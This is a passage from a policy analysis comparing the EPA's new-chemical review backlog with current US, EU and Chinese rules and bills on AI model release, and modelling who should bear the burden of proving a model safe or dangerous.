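Companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, which bind a company to agreed restrictions, and 1,557 new-use rules for other chemicals. Companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when they faced EPA action. If each order, rule and withdrawal concerned a single notice, the EPA intervened in about 13% of cases, including about 4% that ended in a consent order.

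### Approval since 2016

Under the 2016 amendments, a company cannot start production until the EPA has made a finding on the new chemical's risk and taken any action the finding requires. If the agency lacks the data to judge a chemical, it can block or restrict production until the company supplies the data. The law still does not require a standard set of tests with every notice.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) counted the EPA's decisions on premanufacture notices. This table's shares of chemicals restricted or blocked are calculated from those counts.

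| Year of decision | Decisions | Restricted or blocked | Decided within 90 days | Took more than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 88% | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 73% | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 18% | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 45% | 8% | 70% |
| 2021 | 85 | 58% | 6% | 71% |

Over these five years the EPA restricted or blocked 56% of the chemicals it decided on, compared with consent orders for about 4% of notices under the old law. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the older one includes notices that companies later withdrew, and the EPA can still issue a new-use rule for a chemical that the table counts as unrestricted. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

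Nearly all the interventions were restrictions. The EPA blocked 13 chemicals until their makers produced more data, and it permanently prohibited none.

The share of chemicals the EPA restricted or blocked fell from 88% to 18% in two years and then rose again, although the statute stayed the same. The mix of chemicals the EPA finished reviewing each year may explain some of this, but much of it probably reflects how officials chose to apply the law, since the presidency changed hands in 2017 and 2021.

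Every year, more than half of the reviews took over 180 days, twice the 90-day deadline Congress set. The EPA says it almost never missed a deadline, because companies agreed to suspend the review period. When it searched for late decisions without a suspension, it found only 22, which it attributed to data entry errors. Companies have little to gain by refusing a suspension, because they can't start production without a decision.

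### How the queue grew

The new duty took effect immediately, and the EPA had to restart its review of 337 pending notices. About a year later Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, described the resulting backlog as temporary. In *Pace and outcomes of EPA new chemical reviews appear to be on track*, he credited the agency with "enormous progress".

His optimism was premature. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 204 notices under review in January 2021 and 361 in June 2023. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), published by the council, lists 453 as of May 28, 2026, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The council is campaigning for faster reviews, but its figures fit the pattern GAO found.

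The queue grew even though companies were filing far fewer notices. They filed 589 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2015. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) gives 192 new chemical notices for fiscal 2024. At the 2024 rate, the 453 cases pending in 2026 equal more than two years of filings.

Companies also made relatively more use of a lighter process, an exemption for chemicals made in small volumes. A company that will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for one, and the EPA is supposed to decide within 30 days. In fiscal 2015 full notices easily outnumbered these applications, but by fiscal 2024 the 242 exemption applications outnumbered full notices.

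### Staff, fees and incomplete notices

Before 2016 the EPA made formal determinations on about 20% of submissions. Congress then required them for all submissions but kept the programme's funding roughly level for six years. The EPA's chemicals office had about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when it estimated that it needed 374. These employees also had to review chemicals already in use. In June 2022 the division for new chemicals had only two specialists in assessing risks to human health, and new recruits needed long training before they could review chemicals alone.

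The EPA blames a lack of resources for the delays, while GAO also blames poor management. In 2023 GAO found that the agency had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping staff. In 2025 it found that the new chemicals division did not follow most of GAO's recommended management practices. Michal Freedhoff, who then ran the chemicals office, replied that even the most "robust strategic plans" would be useless without resources, according to Manufacturing Dive. Both explanations are probably right. Two specialists were too few for hundreds of notices, however well they were managed, but an agency that doesn't know which skills it lacks can waste new money.

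Companies cause some of the delay. The EPA examined 94 reviews in which it had to redo its engineering assessment because the company provided new information. It had to redo some assessments several times, which added months. The EPA cites changes in planned production volume as one cause, because making more of a chemical usually means more could escape into the environment.

Congress also allowed the EPA to charge higher fees, up to a quarter of the cost of carrying out the law. The EPA's first fee rule, in 2018, raised only about 13% of a cost estimate that the agency called artificially low. Fees now pay for roughly a quarter of the new chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). But Congress authorised the fees for only ten years, so the EPA could lose that income while it still has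 a backlog.

### Who pays for delay, and who pays for haste

Chemical companies argue that delay can harm health, because new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. Freedhoff agreed in 2022 that slow reviews had held back new chemicals, including some designed to replace riskier ones. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for its 2025 report, and 16 complained of delays. Six said that delays favoured older chemicals over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, but a customer who can't wait two years for a new solvent will keep buying the old one.

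The weak point in this argument is the claim that the new chemical is safer than the old one, which a company can't show without testing the new one. The argument is much stronger for a company that has done the tests and still has to wait.

Environmental groups object that the old system let companies sell chemicals whose hazards nobody had checked. GAO similarly found in 2005 that the reviews gave only "limited assurance" of catching risks before chemicals went on sale. An environmental group told GAO in 2023 that speed was the wrong measure of a review meant to be thorough, and that companies could shorten the process by sending complete information at the start. A staff member at PEER, a scientists' advocacy group, likewise complains in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* that reviewers sometimes receive little more than a chemical's name and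 the abstract of one industry study.

Approval also gives the public a decision to challenge. In August 2026 two advocacy groups went to the Ninth Circuit to challenge the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Under the old law the EPA let most new chemicals through without a formal determination, so opponents had much less to contest.

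The before-and-after figures can't settle this dispute. They measure delays and restrictions, but not how many people the restrictions protected or how many were harmed by older chemicals that stayed in use. They also don't isolate the effect of requiring approval, because workloads rose while staffing barely changed, the EPA raised its fees and reorganised the office, and successive administrations applied the law differently. A well-staffed agency might have met the same duty without a large backlog.

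### Reform in 2026

Congressional Republicans published two draft bills early in the year. Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that the House version would speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns the EPA could raise. It would also prioritize chemicals with evidence of greater safety or health benefits, which would partly address the complaint about safer substitutes.

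The Senate draft focuses on new chemicals and would let the EPA collect fees for another 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). At a hearing in March, Democrats argued that the EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul.

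Congress then put off the changes as the midterm elections approached. In September it extended the EPA's fee authority only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Aidala (2026) argues in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees but probably won't change the rest of the law. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027.

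### What an AI waiting period would need

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year to a regulator that has the staff to test eight. If developers can release their models unless the regulator objects in time, 12 untested models reach the public every year. If they need approval, 12 models are still waiting after one year and 24 after two.

A shorter deadline wouldn't fix either problem. Some AI proposals would give the government 30 or 45 days, less than the EPA had for a chemical. That could be enough time for the regulator to check the important tests and repeat a few if the developer had already run them, but it would be far too short if the regulator had to design the tests itself from a general description of the model.

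An AI notification law should therefore list the test results that a notice must contain, and the waiting period should start only when the regulator has them. The law should also let the regulator extend the wait solely because evidence is missing. Otherwise the regulator would be in the EPA's old position of having to show that a model might be dangerous before it could require tests to find out.

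An AI regulator would need enough staff before applications for approval began to arrive. Congress imposed the new duty on the EPA overnight, when hundreds of notices were already pending. An AI law could instead begin with notification and switch to approval once the regulator had shown that it could review models on time. It could also set permanent fees that cover the full cost of each review. Frontier developers spend so much on training that even a thorough review would add little to their costs, but a delay of several months could use up much of a model's commercial life.

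## What powers over AI releases do governments have or propose?

No federal law in the United States yet requires developers to wait for the government before releasing an AI model. The country has an executive order that relies on voluntary participation and several bills that Congress has not passed. The European Union and China have binding rules, and China's rules are the closest to premarket approval.

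### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a scheme for testing frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). They had to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

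The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The 30 days end when these partners get the model, which could be well before the public does.

A developer can ignore all this and release its model at any time. The order requires no evidence and gives no official the power to object, so it is weaker than even premarket notification. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

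That disclaimer stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but not from using other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an existing power to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). A developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

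The order also covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark is classified and officials share the results only "as appropriate", a company may not know in advance what would make its model a covered one. An FDA applicant, by contrast, can get a written statement of the evidence it will need.

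The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order came with no new funding.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Under the bill, developers would be supervised continuously, but the government could stop a model only in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a developer's duties would grow with its size.

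| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report on each new model, before or when deploying it; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
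| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Retain a government-licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

None of these duties makes a developer wait. It can publish the transparency report and release the model on the same day.

The sponsors wanted to spare small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies". But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes too far in limiting its coverage. It would let the Commerce Department raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation, the whole law, including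 its emergency powers, would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the EPA balances the costs and benefits of a pesticide. The government could stop a model only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", so failing the verifier's test would not be enough. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

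The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. If criminals used a model for 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold.

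The word "imminent" is harder to interpret. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the work would take a year. Any deaths would be at least a year away, but the risk would be present on the day of release, so on a literal reading the Secretary could act immediately. The developer would argue that an emergency power must require harm that is expected soon. A court would have to choose between these readings, which would determine whether the Secretary had a narrow emergency power or something close to a general veto over releases.

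An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
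3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. That lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

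A person who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

Under the bill, a model stays available by default. The developer can release it without asking permission, the government has to justify stopping it, and any restriction expires unless the Secretary acts again. These are postmarket powers, though the Secretary could also use them before release because they cover development and internal use. An order could cover only certain users or purposes, or apply only while specified safeguards were missing.

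The chemical programme shows one advantage of this design, which is that no queue of models can build up because none has to wait. The disadvantage is that the government has to spot the danger in time, which means before release if the developer plans to publish the weights. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they were using internally, which should give the government some warning.

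Developers have reason to worry about the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order until a final order existed, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, ordinary review would never happen, as with the 2016 dicamba approval. The Secretary, who issued the order, would also decide the outcome of the hearing. However, the Secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

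To prevent improvised restrictions, the bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a lesser danger, or foreign access to the technology, could argue that this limit did not apply. If that argument succeeded, officials would face fewer procedural checks when they claimed a lesser danger than when they claimed a catastrophic one. Extending the limit to every restriction based on what a model can do could fix this.

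The LessWrong forum commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that under the bill the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events". The criticism is fair, because three of the bill's four kinds of reportable safety incident require no actual harm, yet a series of such incidents would not by itself justify an order.

Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill that would likewise limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that this lets technology companies dictate how many deaths are acceptable. Any law with a harm threshold needs a number, though, and the definition of "imminent" will probably matter more than whether that number is 50 or 20.

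The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from requiring developers to get an approval tied to catastrophic risk before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. It would not create a federal premarket approval requirement.

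### Bills that give the government access first

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, that would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, contrasts this requirement with the voluntary framework in Trump's order.

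The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop tests and best practices, but the board could not refuse a release. The NSA would send the developer "voluntary security guidance". The bill would impose a waiting period but give the government no power to object when it ends. A developer that gave access on August 1 could ignore the guidance and lawfully release the model on August 22.

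Even so, the wait could prevent some harm. The NSA would have to let operators of critical infrastructure test unreleased models against their own systems. An electricity company might find that a model could break into its control software, and repair the flaw before criminals had the same model. Three weeks is a short time to find and repair a flaw, but it is better than starting on the day of release.

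Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, rather than by how much computation was used to train it. The bill would therefore cover a dangerous model even if its developer had trained it efficiently. However, the developer would have to decide whether its own model posed a "serious risk" before anyone else had tested it.

The minimum fine is low. A developer that failed to give access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market. Over a full year, that is $36.5 million, or about 0.7% of an annual revenue of $5 billion. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide the required access.

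Warner later proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). More than doubling the access period would improve testing, but access alone is not a veto. Without the power to refuse a release, a board that found a serious danger on day 44 could only warn the developer, which could release the model the next day.

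Another of Warner's bills, the SAFE AI Act, addresses sexual abuse imagery rather than catastrophic risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models, and federal agencies could not buy systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). A developer could still sell such a system to other customers, so the bill's influence depends on how much the developer wants government contracts.

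The oldest of the current bills is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, announced in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and submit information about their models, and could not deploy a model unless they complied. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

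The bill before Congress would require developers to take part in a testing programme but not to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results would still meet the requirement. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market, which makes it sound like premarket approval.

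The bill is also unclear about whether a developer can deploy a model if the government is slow to test it. If the Energy Department took a year over its tests, a developer that had handed over everything on request could argue that it had complied and was free to deploy. The department could answer that a developer has not taken part in testing until the tests are finished. The first reading makes testing compulsory but gives the department no veto, while the second lets it block a model indefinitely by not finishing the tests. Congress should settle this in the text, since the experience with new chemicals shows how quickly a backlog can build up when deadlines are missed.

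ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the bill as a "serious attempt" at transparency and accountability. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. A year later, he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Proposals to block models outright

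In September 2026 Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. They would also have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) names the negotiators as Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz was negotiating this bill in the same month that he stopped Warner's.

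The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. If developers had to wait for the result before releasing a model, the law would be closer to premarket approval. If they could release it in the meantime, the government would have to find the danger and prove it quickly, as under the FRONTIER Act.

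An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, went further than the current access bills. It would have created an office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill died when its Congress ended.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, rather than have a reviewer decide whether to allow it, and would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. No evidence of safety would lift the ban, so the main dispute would be over whether a given model counted as superintelligent.

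### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will, so the notice may be due during training.

This is notification without a waiting period. Once the developer has sent the notice and met its other duties, such as testing the model and reducing its risks, it can release the model without hearing back. The developer may argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must substantiate the claim, and the Commission can reject it.

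Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

As written, Article 93 of the EU AI Act requires more proof for a mild measure than for a severe one. The Commission can ask for safety measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restriction and withdrawal does not repeat that condition. The Commission would be unwise to rely on this gap, because EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate, and a developer could challenge a withdrawal based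 on thin evidence.

### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't require either step before training or internal use.

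In China, companies wait for the regulator's clearance before opening a chatbot to the public, so the system works in practice like premarket approval. Baidu had offered its Ernie Bot to a limited group of users since March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after regulators had cleared it. The general rules on algorithms, from 2022, describe only notification after the fact, since they allow a company to file within ten working days after a service starts.

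The required evidence is also more specific than in any of the American bills. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary ones. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Many of the prohibited topics are political, however, so good results would provide little evidence about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

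### The rules compared

| Rule or proposal | What must the developer do, and by when? | Who can stop a release, and when? | Who carries the burden? | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may offer access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No one, under the order | No one | Voluntary testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a transparency report by the day of release | The Commerce Secretary, at any time, for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days | The Secretary, to show an imminent catastrophic risk | Postmarket powers that also work before release |
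| Warner's bill of July 2026 | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | No one, once the developer has given access and waited | The developer, but only to give access | A waiting period without a veto |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in Energy Department testing before deployment | The government, if the developer does not comply | The developer, to show that it complied, not that the model is safe | Compulsory testing |
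| Senate draft of September 2026 | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | The government; timing unsettled | Unsettled | A release veto, before or after release |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing it | The Commission, at any time once the model is on the market | The Commission, to justify the restriction | Notification without a wait, plus postmarket powers |
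| China's generative AI rules | Complete a security assessment and filing, in practice before public launch | The regulator, by not accepting the filing | The company | Premarket approval, in practice |

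## Who should have to prove that a model is safe or dangerous?

"Burden of proof" covers three things: who pays for and produces the evidence, who has to persuade the decision-maker, and what happens if nobody decides in time. In drug approval, the company pays for the trials, has to persuade the FDA, and can't sell the drug until the agency decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to do the persuading, and a model would remain available by default. A law can also divide these burdens between the company and the government, as American merger law does.

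### Mergers: companies file, the government sues

Federal law banned mergers that substantially lessen competition decades before it required companies to report them. Companies could close a deal before officials had looked at it, and undoing it was slow and expensive. Supporters of a reporting rule compared undoing a merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). In 1976 Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies report larger deals and wait before closing them.

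According to the website of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews premerger reports alongside the Justice Department, both companies file data about their businesses and wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they may merge. If it wants to know more, it sends a "second request" for documents, and the companies must wait until they have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. After that, the government needs an order from a federal judge to stop the deal.

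The companies produce the evidence, and the government bears the burden of persuasion. If the government doesn't act, the companies can go ahead, but only once they have handed over what it asked for, so a company that holds back documents waits longer. The EPA lacked this leverage over chemical companies before 2016 because it needed evidence of danger before it could demand tests.

About 92% of reported mergers get only a light check, with no further inquiry. The government can still challenge a merger after it closes, though it rarely does.

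The government may also have to justify asking for evidence. In 2024 the FTC lengthened its merger notification form, which by its own estimate raised the average preparation time from 37 hours to 68. The Congressional Research Service explains that a federal court in Texas struck down the new form in February 2026 because the agency had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. The FTC had not named any illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have prevented. It has appealed. An AI regulator would be in a worse position, since it would often want tests for disasters that have never happened. An AI law should therefore let the regulator ask for more evidence without having to show past harm.

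### When is a release worth the risk?

The earlier rule for balancing wrongful approval against wrongful refusal also works for a model that will do harm *H* with probability *p* and will otherwise bring benefit *B*. Releasing it without review has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, which is positive only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

With a benefit of $10 billion and a potential harm of $1 trillion, that means a probability below about 1%.

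A review stops a dangerous model with probability *d*, but it also refuses a good one with probability *w*. Good models that pass arrive late and lose a share *L* of their benefit. The expected value becomes

(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)(1 − *L*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*H*.

When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. If that is the developer, the regulator will block more models, both dangerous and good, and developers will need more time to build their case. The two examples below use invented figures to illustrate this. In both, the benefit is $10 billion and the probability of harm is 1%.

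| | No review | Government must show danger | Developer must show safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a dangerous model | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of refusing a good model | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of benefit lost to delay | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Expected value if the harm is $20 billion | $9.7 billion | $9.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Expected value if the harm is $1 trillion | −$0.1 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.1 billion |

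With these figures, no review is best if the potential harm is below about $137 billion. Between that and about $520 billion, it is best for the government to bear the burden of proof, and above that, the developer. Other figures would move these thresholds, but the burden should still shift towards the developer as the potential harm grows.

The three parts of the burden have separate effects here. Suppose the government still has to persuade, but the developer must hand over all its test results, and this disclosure raises the chance of stopping a dangerous model from 50% to 80%. In the trillion-dollar example, the expected value rises to $7.2 billion, which is higher than if the developer had to persuade. A merger-style law could therefore be better than approval even for very dangerous models.

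That result depends on the regulator finishing its reviews on time. If it finished only half of them on time and the other models were released unchecked, the value under notification would fall to $3.3 billion. Under approval, the value would still be $4.3 billion even if a slow regulator doubled the loss from delay to 40%. A government that expects its regulator to be as short-staffed as the EPA's chemicals office should be wary of treating silence as consent when the potential harm is this large.

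### What only the developer knows

The developer has a model's training records, internal test results and unreleased versions, and outsiders see what it chooses to show them. In 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR extensive internal data but kept the right to redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

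That is a reasonable commercial motive, but a regulator that had to prove danger without such evidence would usually lose. Outsiders who see the evidence may disagree with the company. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

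All this strongly supports making developers produce the evidence, but it gives less support to making them prove that a model is safe, because a regulator that has the evidence can make its own case.

An alternative to premarket review is to let developers release what they like and make them pay for any damage. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares liability with regulation and names four factors that determine which is better: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

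His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the middle two into a formula. If a company could do harm *h*, has assets *y* and faces a lawsuit with probability *q*, it will take precautions as if the harm were only

*q* × min(*h*, *y*).

If a developer had $100 billion in assets, its model could do $1 trillion of harm, and victims managed to sue half the time, the developer would take precautions suited to $50 billion of harm, a twentieth of the real figure.

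In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how risky each company is, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Combining regulation with liability is generally best, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to exceed the minimum standard. But if companies could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, that threat adds no precaution beyond what regulation requires. Catastrophic AI risks look more like that case. Making developers produce evidence about their own models gives the regulator some of the information it lacks, so it doesn't have to treat every model alike.

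Advance review can help developers. When courts make mistakes, lawsuits become hard to predict and companies hold back useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that checking safety beforehand and reducing or removing liability for companies that comply can bring more of those products to market. Medtronic got this kind of protection from liability for its approved catheter.

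### Harm that cannot be undone

If a developer could withdraw a model in time to prevent 90% of the trillion-dollar harm in the example above, the potential harm would fall to $100 billion, and releasing the model without review would be slightly better than either burden-of-proof rule. Developers could do this with some hosted models, but they can't recall published weights or pathogen-making instructions that users have already copied.

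*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how a society should adopt a technology it may be unable to abandon. In the paper's model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have switched by then will be stuck with it. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so it is best to switch the least dangerous industries first and the others later.

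Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and half the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. The yearly risk that an industry gets stuck in a disaster therefore starts at

20% × 5% × 50% = 0.5%.

For the least dangerous industry, the damage would cancel out everything it produced. At the example's interest and growth rates, permanently losing all its output is equivalent to losing 50 times its current yearly output. With a 0.5% risk each year, the expected loss from switching is 0.5% × 50, or 25% of a year's output, every year. The industry should therefore wait until the new technology is more than 25% more productive than the old one. The more dangerous industries should wait longer, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

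If the new technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are large. Faster improvement is a reason to wait only when the potential damage is large. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

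Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. That supports outside control, but not necessarily a veto over releases. Their model is about how quickly industries adopt a technology, and they propose taxes or a temporary ban on its use in the most dangerous industries.

In their example, 30 days without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming from 20% to only 19.9%. A regulator that spent a 30-day review waiting to see what happened would learn almost nothing, so the review is worth having only if somebody runs tests. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. If people learn how to use AI safely mainly by using it, an early release to a limited group becomes more attractive.

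### What delay costs

The best-known estimate of the harm done by premarket review comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the law, and concluded that patients had lost much more from the missing drugs than they ever had from bad ones.

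A before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the whole drop. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful, and the easier discoveries may have been running out. The FDA found about a third of the drugs from 1938 to 1962 ineffective, so some of the missing drugs would have been useless. But if the same share of the new ingredients was ineffective, companies had been introducing about 28 effective ones a year, and a fall to 16 is still large.

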